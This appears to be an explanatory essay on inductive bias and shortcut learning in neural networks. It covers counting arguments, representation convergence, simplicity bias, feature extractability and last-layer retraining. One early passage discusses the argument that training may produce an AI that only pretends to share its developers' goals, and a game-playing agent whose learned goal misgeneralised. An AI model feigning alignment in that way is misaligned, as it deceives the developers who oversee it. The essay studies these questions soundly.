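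David Lewis argued in 1983 that any two things share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others, so properties in this abundant sense cannot explain why some things are more alike than others. He proposed that some properties are objectively more *natural*, and that things resemble each other by sharing these. On this view, green is more natural than grue, whatever vocabulary someone starts with. Blumson defends a related response to the ugly duckling theorem, in which all the properties still count but the more natural or important ones get more weight when measuring resemblance.

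A learner that favoured natural properties would be unlikely to adopt rules like A. It would still have to choose between shape and colour, both of which seem natural. It might also do worse when the intended concept is not very natural. Yudkowsky argues in *Magical Categories* that "smile", as Hibbard meant it, is an "unnatural category", because what people want to count as a smile depends on what they value. A certain curve of the mouth may well be a more natural property, but molecular smileys have it too.

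### Learners do not choose at random

The mathematics so far shows that learners need a bias that the data do not supply, but it gives no reason to expect a bad bias. Alex Turner, an AI researcher, complains that Yudkowsky's enormous numbers work as a hidden argument against good generalisation. He says the success of neural networks has proved that argument wrong or irrelevant.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope developed this criticism in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They were criticising the claim that training will probably produce an AI that only pretends to share its developers' goals, because more goals would lead an AI to pretend than would not. They parodied this argument by saying that, by the same reasoning, training should nearly always produce a network that memorises its training examples. Networks that memorise can do anything on other inputs, while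 networks that generalise must do something quite specific, so there are more ways to memorise.

Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers. The number of functions that agree with all 992 training problems has more than 430 million digits, and almost none of these functions gets even half of the other problems right. The network generalised anyway. Networks can represent the bad functions. Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks to fit the training data and fail on everything else. These "poisoned" networks had near-perfect training accuracy but did no better than chance on held-out data, and their weights were often close to those of good networks. Ordinary training did not produce these poisoned networks, and it reached 98.5 per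 cent accuracy on the held-out data.

This is a decisive objection to treating every surviving rule as equally likely, but it is weaker evidence that networks learn what people intend, because the unseen addition problems came from the same source as the training problems. No shortcut works on one set and fails on the other. In the world of eight objects, all sixteen rules would pass such a test. Belrose and Pope mention work by John Miller and colleagues, who found that accuracy carries over predictably even to test sets that look fairly different. But they also say that networks generalise "imperfectly", and the imperfections may be in the conflict cases.

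An experiment published by Langosco and colleagues in 2022 supports both sides. They trained a program to play a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program kept running to the right. Putting the coin elsewhere in a few per cent of the training levels was enough to correct this. We would not expect such a small change to work if we only counted the rules that fit the training levels, because the extra levels still leave an astronomical number of rules, and hardly any of them amount to seeking coins. The program seems to have been likely to learn only a few rules, but without the extra levels it learned the wrong one.

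In Yudkowsky's argument, which concept a system learns depends on how it learns, not on chance. He also thought the system's bias toward some concepts would be hard to match to what people want, but the number of possible concepts is not evidence for that.

### What to count instead

One response to Turner's essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* was that people who make counting arguments don't usually mean to count functions. They could count settings of a network's weights instead. Many settings produce the same function, and training might be more likely to find a function that more settings produce.

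The example with four pictures and two weights shows how much difference this makes. If we draw both weights at random from the same bell curve and keep only the pairs that label the two training pictures correctly, half of those pairs give the colour rule and half give the shape rule. None gives the "both" or "either" rule, although all four rules would count equally if we were just counting rules.

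Now suppose φ records colour as +3 or −3 instead of +1 or −1. All four pictures still have different representations, so the system can still tell them apart. But about 80 per cent of the pairs that fit the training pictures now give the colour rule. Making colour more prominent in the representation has changed the likely classification rule, and testing which pictures the system can tell apart would not reveal this change.

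Counting weights has problems of its own, which *Counting arguments in AI safety* compares to Bertrand's paradox. The paradox is about the chance that a random line across a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The question has no answer until someone specifies how the line is drawn. The chance is one third if one chooses two points on the circumference, one half if one chooses a point along a radius, and one quarter if one chooses the line's midpoint anywhere in the circle.

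A commenter objected that friendly superintelligences would be rare under nearly any method of sampling a very large network's weights. Someone replied that only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs all the time. This is a good reply, but it leaves the matter open because we still need to find out what the selection process favours.

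Simplicity is the best-studied candidate. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of some data is the length of the shortest program that produces them. Goldblum and colleagues argue that real data sets have much lower complexity than random ones, and that neural networks are biased towards low complexity. They rearranged tables of data on flight delays and advertising clicks as images, then trained networks designed for photographs on them. The networks still learned the true labels more readily than random ones. The language model GPT-3 had a bias towards simpler number sequences, which was stronger in larger versions, and even untrained language models had some of this bias.

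*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) had already proposed a preference for simplicity as a universal bias that would work on all interesting problems. Wolpert is right to object that arguments from this kind of mathematics just assume that the world is simple, but the assumption is reasonable and has a good record. It also explains why the network that learned to add did not memorise.

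Simplicity doesn't settle which concept people intended. It counts against "shape if smooth, colour if rough", which probably nobody wanted, but "round" and "red" are about equally simple, and in other cases the shortcut may be simpler than the intended concept. It takes experiments to find out which one a network tends to learn.

### Do capable learners converge?

The choice would be much less worrying if all capable learners came to favour the same few concepts, and these were also ours. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, calls a version of this idea the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. Under this hypothesis, the world's structure makes certain summaries of it useful to almost any learner, so different learners will find the same ones. The idea is close to Lewis's naturalness, but researchers can test its predictions.

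Most of the recent evidence concerns a related idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reported that as vision models and language models get larger, they become more alike in which inputs they place close together and which they place far apart. It suggested that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", but says there is no consensus on what the models are converging towards.

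In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues argued that larger models can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to convergence. For example, comparing every layer of one model with every layer of another and keeping the best match gives models with more layers more chances of a high score. They shuffled the inputs to estimate the scores that chance would produce, then corrected for them. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the trend towards similar overall structure largely disappeared after this correction. Larger models' representations were still more similar in which inputs were each other's nearest neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were.

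Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction may have removed the larger trend because of how it handles the best match over layers. They regard overall convergence as an open question. Agreement about which inputs are neighbours has held up better, and it is enough to make a shared bias plausible, because two learners that give similar labels to neighbouring inputs will generalise in much the same way if they agree on the neighbours.

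It is also hard to decide what counts as the same representation. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that almost any two models match if the inputs are few enough and the standard is loose enough, but different models generally cannot meet a standard that requires identical distances. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models trained on different kinds of data share structure, but rejects the Platonic version because it is unclear what the models are supposed to be approaching.

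Even full agreement on φ would not determine g. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports something like this in language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. The models processed their inputs in similar ways but were much less alike in how they turned those inputs into decisions. They were most similar on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Untrained models were also more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.864 compared with 0.612 on a common measure of overall similarity. The paper takes this as a sign that much of the agreement comes from the models' shared design. That may be right, but Gröger and colleagues found this measure unreliable without correction, so the exact figures are less trustworthy than the finding that the models were more alike in processing inputs than in making decisions.

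*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects these results to an older puzzle in philosophy, the *disjunction problem*. A frog snaps at flies and at other small black dots. Where nearly all the dots are flies, its behaviour fits both the description "it detects flies" and the description "it detects dots". Two frogs with identical brains would agree perfectly, but their agreement wouldn't show which description was correct. Belrose and Pope think the question has no precise answer and doesn't need one, because a system only has to behave correctly in the situations it is likely to encounter. That is reasonable for a frog in its usual pond, but Yudkowsky was worried about a machine that could change its surroundings, as a frog would if it filled the pond with dots that weren't flies.

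## When several features predict the label, which does a network use?

In the world of four pictures, with colour recorded as ±3 and shape as ±1, random weights that fitted the training pictures gave the colour rule about 80 per cent of the time. But engineers train weights rather than drawing them at random, and the training procedure can make a likely result certain.

### Two perfect features

Logistic regression is about the simplest classifier that shows this. It gives an input (x₁, x₂) the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. Suppose every training input with correct label y has the form (a·y, b·y), where a and b are positive. Then either feature alone predicts the label perfectly.

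*Gradient descent* repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. The usual measure of error for one example is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m = y(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂). For these inputs, m = a·w₁ + b·w₂. With a step size of η, each step changes the weights by

Δ(w₁, w₂) = η · (a, b) / (1 + e^m)

Each training step moves the weights in the direction (a, b). If the weights start at zero, they equal c·(a, b) after every step, where c is positive and grows during training. The conflict input (a, −b) then scores c(a² − b²). With a = 3 and b = 1, the score is 8c, which is positive, so the classifier labels this input by the first feature from the first step onward.

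Neither more training nor *weight decay*, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, can change the label. More training only makes c larger, and weight decay makes c smaller without changing the proportions.

Most of the learning also happens very quickly. With η = 1, the first step takes the weights to (1.5, 0.5), which gives every training example a score of 5 in the right direction. The second step is about 75 times smaller than the first. Pezeshki and colleagues analysed this effect in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). Once one feature has made the examples correct, little error remains for learning another. They trained a network with 500 hidden units on two slightly different arrangements of points. In the first, a straight line could separate the classes, and the network learned to use only the horizontal axis. In the second, the points were shifted slightly so that no straight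 line could separate them, and the network used both axes. Longer training, weight decay and several other standard changes did not make the network use both axes on the first arrangement.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved a more general result about logistic regression. If some straight boundary separates the classes, the weights grow without limit during training, but their direction settles on that of the *maximum-margin* boundary, the one farthest from the nearest training examples. In the example above, the direction (3, 1) already gives that boundary. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how, with messier data, late training makes the weights larger while slowly rotating them towards the maximum-margin direction.

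### What an untrained network makes easy

In a photograph, colour and shape don't come with assigned values such as 3 and 1. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, looked for an equivalent in image networks by examining them before and after training.

They made two sets of artificial images. Each Navon image shows a large letter built from small copies of a different letter, so the large letter is the shape and the small one is the texture. Each Trifeature image shows one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They made 100 versions of each combination, which gave a pool of 100,000 images.

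The activity of an untrained network, whose weights are random, still depends on the picture, so a probe can find features in it. In an untrained AlexNet, an early image network, a linear probe on the last convolutional layer identified the colour of a Trifeature image perfectly. Shape was harder to decode, and texture was hardest. For the Navon images, probes on the same layer identified the large letter and the small letter each more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 4.3 per cent for guessing.

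Hermann and Lampinen then trained networks on Trifeature images in which two features predicted the label perfectly and the third was irrelevant. When colour and shape both predicted the label, colour was almost perfectly decodable after training and shape much less so. In some layers, shape was less decodable than before training. When shape and texture both predicted the label, shape was more decodable than texture. The feature that was easier to decode before training was also easier to decode afterwards, and the larger network ResNet-50 gave the same order.

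These results show what can be decoded, which doesn't establish what determined the labels. Another experiment measured which features a network relied on. The inputs were strings of 32 ones and zeros. The first half contained an easy feature that a weighted sum could extract. The second half contained a harder one that required an "exclusive or", which tests whether exactly one of two things is true, so knowing only one of them doesn't help. The harder feature matched the label 90 per cent of the time, and the researchers varied how often the easy one did.

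To measure how much the network relied on each feature, they tested it on data where the other feature did not predict the label. When the easy feature was a poor guide, the network relied on the harder one. But by the time the easy feature was right 80 per cent of the time, the network had switched to it, even though following the harder feature whenever the two disagreed would have given the highest accuracy. Probes could reliably decode the harder feature only when the network was using it.

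They also trained a network to report both features, and its representations closely resembled those of a network trained on the easy feature alone. This is another reason to be cautious about the similarity scores in the debate over Platonic representations, because two networks could score highly by sharing the easy features and still differ on the hard ones.

### What counts as a shortcut

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave the usual definition of a shortcut in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. A shortcut is a decision rule that fits the training data and works on new data from the same source, but doesn't work as people intended on data from elsewhere. They sorted decision rules by which of these three tests they pass, with fewer rules passing each successive test.

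In one demonstration, a small network learned to distinguish stars from moons. The training stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could have used shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It used position, and it did no better than guessing when the researchers moved the objects.

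Position was an easy rule for this network to use, even though it involves two opposite corners. The network could get the answer from one weighted sum, adding the pixels in two corners and subtracting those in the other two. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, could not have taken this shortcut. They list the architecture as one source of inductive bias, along with the training data, the measure of error and the optimisation method.

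Animals learn shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, despite their poor colour vision, but were actually using the smell of the paint.

Later definitions are more mathematical but don't cover quite the same cases. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) splits an input into a core part and a spurious part, and defines shortcut learning as reliance on the spurious part. The spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks during training, but carries none once the system is in use. This definition works well when the intended feature doesn't perfectly predict the label. When it does, no other feature can add information about the label, so neither colour in the four pictures nor position in the stars and moons would count as spurious.

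Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, define shortcuts by comparing pairs of inputs. For digits printed in colour, one would measure how often the model wrongly separates pairs that differ in colour but share a class, and how often it wrongly joins pairs that share a colour but differ in class. If colour misleads the model more than the digit does, colour is a shortcut relative to the digit. Li and colleagues prove that any model with accuracy strictly between 0 and 100 per cent has some shortcut in this sense. The theorem tells us little about any particular feature such as colour, because the model's own output counts as a feature and always satisfies the definition. A useful account has to pick out shortcuts that one could identify before seeing the model's mistakes.

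### Simplicity and its costs

A network may use the simplest feature that predicts the label. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature. If all the positive examples have a high value of the feature and all the negative ones a low value, the boundary needs one piece. If positive and negative examples alternate in five bands, it needs four.

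They proved that a network with one hidden layer, trained on a one-cut feature and a three-band feature that both predicted the label perfectly, would rely almost entirely on the one-cut feature. This held even when the one-cut feature separated the classes by a much smaller distance. A maximum-margin network would have used both features. In the logistic example, by contrast, the weaker feature kept a third of the weight.

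Researchers made images with a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks learned to classify these images by the digit alone. When the researchers replaced the photographs with random ones from the set, the networks' outputs hardly changed. The photographs were learnable too, since one of the four networks reached 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained on them alone.

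In one experiment, the simple feature could predict the label correctly at most 95 per cent of the time, while each of the complex features, which had seven bands, predicted it correctly every time. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100 per cent accuracy on new data. Networks trained with it reached about 95 per cent and ignored the complex features. Trying many learning rates, batch sizes and strengths of weight decay did not help, and neither did combining several networks or using *adversarial training*, which trains a network on inputs altered to fool it.

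This complicates the last section's case for simplicity, because the same bias that keeps a network from memorising sums can keep it from using a better feature. The bands are artificial, though, and Shah and colleagues only conjectured that real shortcuts are usually simple. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, pointed out that such demonstrations relied on data assembled to make the features easy to define. They gave a rigorous definition of the bias for networks with one hidden layer.

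### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's *predictivity* from its *availability*, which earlier work had often conflated. Predictivity is how often the feature gives the right label. Availability is whatever makes a network more likely to use the feature than its predictivity would justify, such as being large or easy to extract.

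One study used data with a core feature that predicted the label correctly 90 per cent of the time and a shortcut feature that was larger but somewhat less reliable. The researchers compared each trained network with the statistically best classifier for the same data, because that classifier can also make some use of the less reliable feature. When the shortcut was 64 times as large as the core feature and correct 85 per cent of the time, networks relied on it more than the best classifier did, and this excess was greater in deeper networks.

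Linear models were nearly unbiased, unlike in the example with 3 and 1, because the classes overlapped in these data. No boundary separated the classes perfectly, so there was a best finite set of weights. Making a feature three times larger makes its best weight three times smaller, and the predicted labels stay the same. When the classes don't overlap, no finite weights are best, and a feature's scale affects the direction in which the weights grow.

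In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023), Puli and colleagues trained a linear model on data with one feature that always predicted the label correctly and a scaled-up shortcut that usually did. The model relied more on the shortcut, even after training had reduced the error to around one billionth. It used the shortcut for most examples and overfitted to the exceptions. Puli and colleagues attribute this to the pull towards the maximum margin.

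For networks with a common kind of nonlinear unit, Hermann and colleagues derived an approximate formula for the trade-off between predictivity and availability. Let a be a feature's scale, which represents its availability, and μ a measure of its predictivity. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product a·μ, so it can favor a less predictive feature if that feature is available enough. If two features are equally predictive, the network is more sensitive to the more available one.

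They found similar effects in pictures. A network trained on images of a circle and a square, each coloured according to one of the features, relied more on the larger object even when its colour was the poorer guide. In a set of bird photographs called Waterbirds, where water or land behind the bird usually matches its type, enlarging the bird or removing colour from the background improved accuracy on birds in the wrong setting. (The best-known preference of this kind, for texture over shape in photographs, has a literature of its own.)

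### Leading patterns in the tangent kernel

Availability still needs an explanation that works for features nobody has scaled by hand. One 2026 account uses the *neural tangent kernel*. For a network f with weights θ, the kernel compares two inputs:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

Here ∇f(x) gives how much the output for x would change if each weight changed slightly. The kernel therefore measures how much a training step on x′ also changes the output for x. In logistic regression it is x · x′. If colour is ±3 and shape is ±1, the red triangle is (3, 1), the red circle is (3, −1) and the green triangle is (−3, 1). The kernel is 8 for the red triangle and red circle, and −8 for the two triangles. A step that raises the red triangle's score therefore also raises the red circle's and lowers the green triangle's, so the learner is already generalising by colour.

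An *eigenfunction* of the kernel is a pattern of outputs that training can adjust without changing the other such patterns. Its *eigenvalue* κ determines how quickly training adjusts it. Under squared error, in a very wide network whose kernel stays constant, the error left in a pattern after time t is proportional to e^(−ηκt). If all four pictures are equally common, the colour pattern has an eigenvalue of 9 and the shape pattern an eigenvalue of 1. By the time training has halved the error in the shape pattern, it has removed 99.8 per cent of the error in the colour pattern.

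Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, applied this to data that form clusters, where most examples belong to clusters in which the shortcut holds. In a linear network, the features of the bigger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them first. Learning first need not mean mattering most in the end, so Lim and colleagues also calculated the weights after training. For clusters at right angles to each other and one unit from the origin, a cluster with share π of the data gets a weight of

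π / (σ² + π)

where σ² is the variance within clusters. If σ² is 1, a cluster with 90 per cent of the data gets 0.47 and one with 10 per cent gets 0.09. If σ² is 0.01, they get 0.99 and 0.91. So the advantage of the majority lasts after training when the clusters are spread out, but nearly disappears when they are tight.

This calculation uses squared error, which does not favour a maximum margin. Puli and colleagues had used a penalty on large outputs to control the margin, and Lim and colleagues also showed that as this penalty grows, the solution approaches the squared-error one. So a preference for the maximum margin can't be the only cause of shortcut learning.

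Their evidence from real photographs is weaker. In a ResNet-18, shortcut labels aligned more closely with the kernel's leading patterns than correct labels did. But the researchers had chosen the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so the comparison is less independent than it looks. They also acknowledge that a cluster's distance from the origin raises its eigenvalue but can reduce its final influence, so the kernel may correctly rank how quickly the network learns features but not how much it relies on them.

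### Waiting for the weights to shrink

Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, are more hopeful about long training. In their account, a network reaches a shortcut solution first, but weight decay keeps shrinking the weights. If the intended solution has smaller weights, the network should eventually move to it. Let V be the sum of the squared weights in each solution, and λ the strength of the decay. The wait is then proportional to

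(1 / ηλ) · log(V_shortcut / V_intended)

Too little decay should leave the shortcut in place, and too much should prevent learning altogether. This fits *grokking*, in which a network first memorises examples (of modular arithmetic, for instance) and learns the general rule much later.

A shortcut can need a smaller weight than the alternative. In the logistic example, a training score of 1 takes a weight of 1/3 on the first feature, which is the shortcut, or 1 on the second, so weight decay favours the shortcut. Truong and Truong assume that shortcuts need larger weights because shortcuts concentrate large weights in a few channels. Yet when they explain why training reaches the shortcut first, they say that the shortcut has the smaller norm.

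Their experiments also gave mixed results. They put coloured borders around small photographs in ten classes, using a different colour for each class, and tested the networks on photographs without borders.

| How often the border matched the class in training | Accuracy without borders |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 78.2 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 74.8 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 58.5 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 10.2 per cent |

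With perfect borders, the network did no better than guessing. With 95 per cent borders, a small network did best under weak decay, scoring 58 to 69 per cent, compared with 55 to 58 per cent under the intermediate decay that should have helped. A ResNet-18 did follow the predicted pattern, scoring 73.9, 78.1 and 74.7 per cent under weak, intermediate and strong decay. The formula for the wait failed on these photographs. On Waterbirds, accuracy for the worst-performing group stayed between 7 and 9 per cent whatever the decay, and on a set of celebrity faces the weakest decay gave the best result. Truong and Truong attribute the last two failures to the two solutions not differing cleanly in norm. If they are right, someone has to check the norms before relying on weight decay to remove a shortcut.

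### Training examples as players

Li and colleagues treat training as an evolutionary game. Each training example is a player with two strategies. It can push the weights towards a part of the network that detects the core feature, or towards another part that detects the shortcut. An example's payoff is how much its own error falls. Strategies with higher payoffs spread, and examples occasionally switch strategies at random.

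The players do better when they coordinate, so it is stable for all of them to use the core feature or for all of them to use the shortcut. Early in training the shortcut usually has the advantage, because it tends to account for more of the variation in the inputs. In a set of coloured digits, colour (the shortcut) accounted for 25 per cent of the variance and digit class (the core feature) for 17 per cent.

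Which strategy lasts depends on how many examples each training step uses. In *full-batch* training, every example plays against the average of the whole set, and Li and colleagues prove that the shortcut strategy wins in the long run. In *mini-batch* training, each step uses a small random sample. Some samples happen to contain mostly examples playing the core strategy, which do well together, and under the theorem's conditions that strategy eventually takes over.

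The proofs assume that the two parts of the network exist and are separate. The experiment on coloured digits gives the predictions only modest support. At the end of training, the network's gradients still grouped the digits by colour with full batches, but by class with batches of 128. Accuracy on new digits from the same source, however, was 97.10 per cent with full batches and 98.06 per cent with batches of 128. Colour matched the label 90 per cent of the time, so a network that used only colour would have scored about 90 per cent. Even the full-batch network must also have used something else to classify many of the exceptions.

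Shah and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with the theorem. They used mini-batches throughout and tried several sizes, and their networks still relied on the worse feature.

| | Lim and colleagues | Truong and Truong | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the shortcut leads at first | Most examples belong to its clusters | It is easier for training to reach | It explains more of the variation in the inputs |
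| Effect of longer training | Its influence remains | It goes, given moderate weight decay and a smaller-norm alternative | It can go with small batches but not with full ones |
| Effect of noisier inputs | Stronger shortcut | No specific prediction | Stronger shortcut |

The kernel and the game lead to the same prediction about noise, but for different reasons. In the kernel, spread within the clusters gives the majority more influence, while in the game the network can memorise noise instead of learning the core feature. Consistent with the prediction, Li and colleagues found that adding noise to coloured digits increased reliance on colour. This seems the safest of the new predictions, though it needs testing on less artificial data.

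### When more training helps

A shortcut that correctly predicts every training label leaves no errors for the intended feature to correct. This happened in the logistic example, in the networks that ignored photographs of cars and trucks, and with the coloured borders that perfectly predicted the label. Training longer didn't help, and ordinary weight decay favours the intended solution only if that solution has a smaller weight norm.

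Longer training can remove the shortcut, without weight decay or small batches, when the training data include exceptions to it. Suppose the inputs are again of the form (3y, y), except that one in a thousand is (−3y, y), for which the first feature predicts the wrong label and the second still predicts the right one. After the first step of full-batch training, with η = 1, the classifier labels 99.9 per cent of the examples correctly by following the first feature. But the exceptions keep producing error, and the second weight slowly grows. After roughly 2,000 steps it is large enough for the classifier to label the exceptions correctly too, and the classifier then labels every conflict case of this kind by the second feature.

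It works because the classifier has no other way to get the exceptions right. But real inputs have many other details, and a network with enough capacity can use them to memorise each exception separately. Shah and colleagues' networks seem to have done this. They reached between 98 and 99.9 per cent accuracy on training data where the simple feature alone allows only 95, but scored about 95 on new data. Puli and colleagues' linear model did much the same.

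Training longer is therefore most promising when the data contain exceptions and the intended feature is an easier way to fit them than memorising. Adding a few more exceptions may help more than adding many more steps, as it did for the program that learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Weight decay can also help if memorising takes larger weights, but engineers can't assume that it will. They also can't tell from a near-zero training error whether the network fitted the exceptions by using the intended feature or by memorising them. To find out, they need to test it on conflict cases it hasn't seen.

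## Can a model represent the intended feature and still classify by another?

A network that fails on conflict cases may lack the intended feature and need to learn it. Or it may represent the feature but give it too little weight, in which case changing the last step of the classification may be enough. The networks that Hermann and Lampinen trained were often between these two cases, because probes could still partly decode many of the features that training had suppressed.

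### Grammar or the word "the"

RoBERTa is a language model that first learns to fill in hidden words in ordinary text (*pretraining*) and is then trained further on a smaller set of labelled examples (*fine-tuning*). In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa on labels that fitted two rules equally well and tested which rule it adopted.

One rule in each pair depended on grammar and the other on the surface of the sentence. The four linguistic features were whether the main verb ended in "-ing", whether the sentence had an adjective, whether it had an irregular past-tense verb, and whether it was built like "Sue is eager to sleep" or like "Sue is likely to sleep". ("Eager" describes Sue, while "likely" describes her sleeping.) The five surface features were whether the sentence contained "the", began with "the", had "the" before "a", was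 longer than a certain length, or was capitalized like a title. Pairing each linguistic feature with each surface feature gave 20 tasks.

Checking for an "-ing" verb is not enough to apply the main-verb rule. "Cats who eat mice are purring" satisfies the rule and "Cats who are eating mice purr" does not, though both contain an "-ing" verb. In one task, every training sentence that satisfied the rule also contained "the", and none of the others did. Every test sentence had exactly one of the two features, so all of them were conflict cases.

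The researchers measured the result with a *linguistic bias score*, the correlation between the model's answers and the linguistic rule's answers on the test sentences. A score of 1 means the model always followed the linguistic rule, and −1 means it always followed the surface rule. A model that follows the linguistic rule on a share *a* of the sentences, and errs equally often on both classes, has a score of 2*a* − 1.

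A low score would mean little if the model could not tell a main verb from other verbs, because it could then classify only by the word "the". Warstadt and colleagues therefore ran nine control tasks, one for each feature, with labels that matched only that feature. The test sentences used different templates from the training sentences, and different key words where vocabulary mattered, so memorising would not have helped. Models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly on adjectives and on the "eager" construction. On the other seven features, models scored close to the maximum even after a million words of pretraining. The researchers excluded results from any model that scored below 0.7 on the relevant control.

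They pretrained twelve models, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and also tested the public version of RoBERTa, which had been pretrained on about 30 billion. When the fine-tuning labels fitted both the surface rule and the linguistic rule perfectly, their own models mostly followed the surface rule. Only the public model leaned towards the linguistic rules, and it still followed the surface rule much of the time.

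The researchers then replaced 10, 30 or 100 of the 10,000 sentences in a training set (0.1, 0.3 or 1 per cent) with exceptions that fitted only the linguistic rule.

| Words of pretraining | Share of exceptions at which linguistic rules began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Never fully, even at 1 per cent |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3 and 1 per cent |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent |
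| About 30 billion | Partly with no exceptions at all |

A model needs far less text to become able to classify by a grammatical feature than to prefer doing so. This preference also depended on the pair of features. The public model usually did not classify by the word "the", even when it perfectly matched the labels. Most of the models made little use of sentence length, but they strongly preferred capital letters to grammar.

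The step from 1 billion to 30 billion words changes the type of text as well as the amount, because the public model was also trained on news and web pages, while the others were trained only on Wikipedia and self-published books. This difference doesn't affect the trend from 10 million to 1 billion words.

Fine-tuning changed the whole network in both the controls and the main tasks. Passing a control therefore shows that a pretrained model can readily learn to classify by main verbs, but not that information about main verbs survives in a network that has learned to classify by "the".

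### How easily a feature comes out

Even when a model passes a control, one feature can be much easier for it to use than another. This may explain an error made by BERT, a language model similar to RoBERTa. After fine-tuning to judge whether one sentence implies another, BERT classified "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", because the sentences share all their words. It did so even though 10 per cent of the training examples with this kind of overlap contradicted the shortcut, and probes could recover who did what to whom from BERT's representations more than 90 per cent of the time.

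Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, proposed that a model's choice depends on the number of exceptions and on how *extractable* each feature is. They measured extractability by *minimum description length*. Imagine sending someone the labels for a set of inputs that they already have. You send the labels in batches, and a classifier trained on the earlier batches predicts the next one, so only its mistakes and doubts cost much to correct. A feature that the classifier learns quickly and accurately takes few bits in total. The relative extractability of the intended feature is then

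MDL(shortcut) / MDL(intended feature)

which is high when the intended feature is the easier one.

They first trained a small network on sequences of ten numbers, with the presence of a 2 as the shortcut. When the intended feature was the presence of a 1, which is about as easy to extract, the network learned it perfectly from exceptions in 0.1 per cent of the data. When the intended feature was whether the first number equalled the last, which had a description about a thousand times as long as the shortcut's, the network kept relying on the shortcut even when exceptions made up a large part of the data.

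They repeated the test with pretrained language models, which had to recognise the grammatical sentences in 20 sets of English sentences. In one set, the grammatical sentences always contained "no" or "not". They looked for the smallest share of exceptions at which each model became almost perfect. The more extractable the intended feature was, the fewer exceptions the model needed, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5. Both models could learn every intended feature almost perfectly when no other feature competed with it. When the intended feature was the easier one, they learned it without needing any exceptions.

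Warstadt and colleagues' results would make sense if more pretraining made grammar more extractable. But Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that extractability causes a model to use a feature, since they did not vary extractability while holding everything else fixed. They also measured extractability by training the whole network, so they were partly using how fast a network learns a feature to predict which feature it will learn. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) lists several other ways to define how easy a feature is to use, including how well a probe can decode it before training and how small a model can learn it, and notes that ease of use is hard to define uniquely.

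*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports that training by reward, like training on labels, favors features that are easier to extract. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) tested models by putting ambiguous examples in the prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged. On tasks about pairs of sentences, OpenAI's davinci model tended to classify by shallow features such as shared words, while text-davinci-002, a related model trained to follow instructions, tended to classify by meaning. The instruction training may have included similar tasks, so the difference may come from practice on them rather than a general preference for meaning.

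### Refitting the last layer

In the language model experiments, fine-tuning changed the whole network, so we can't separate a change in φ from a change in g. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) kept φ fixed in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*.

Their main example was the Waterbirds set, in which a network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds pasted onto photographs of water or land. Of the 4,795 training images, 240 show a bird against the wrong background. The procedure had three steps:

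1. Train a network on all the images in the ordinary way.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer, so that each image keeps the same representation.
3. Discard the last layer and fit a new one by logistic regression, on a small set in which every combination of bird and background is equally common.

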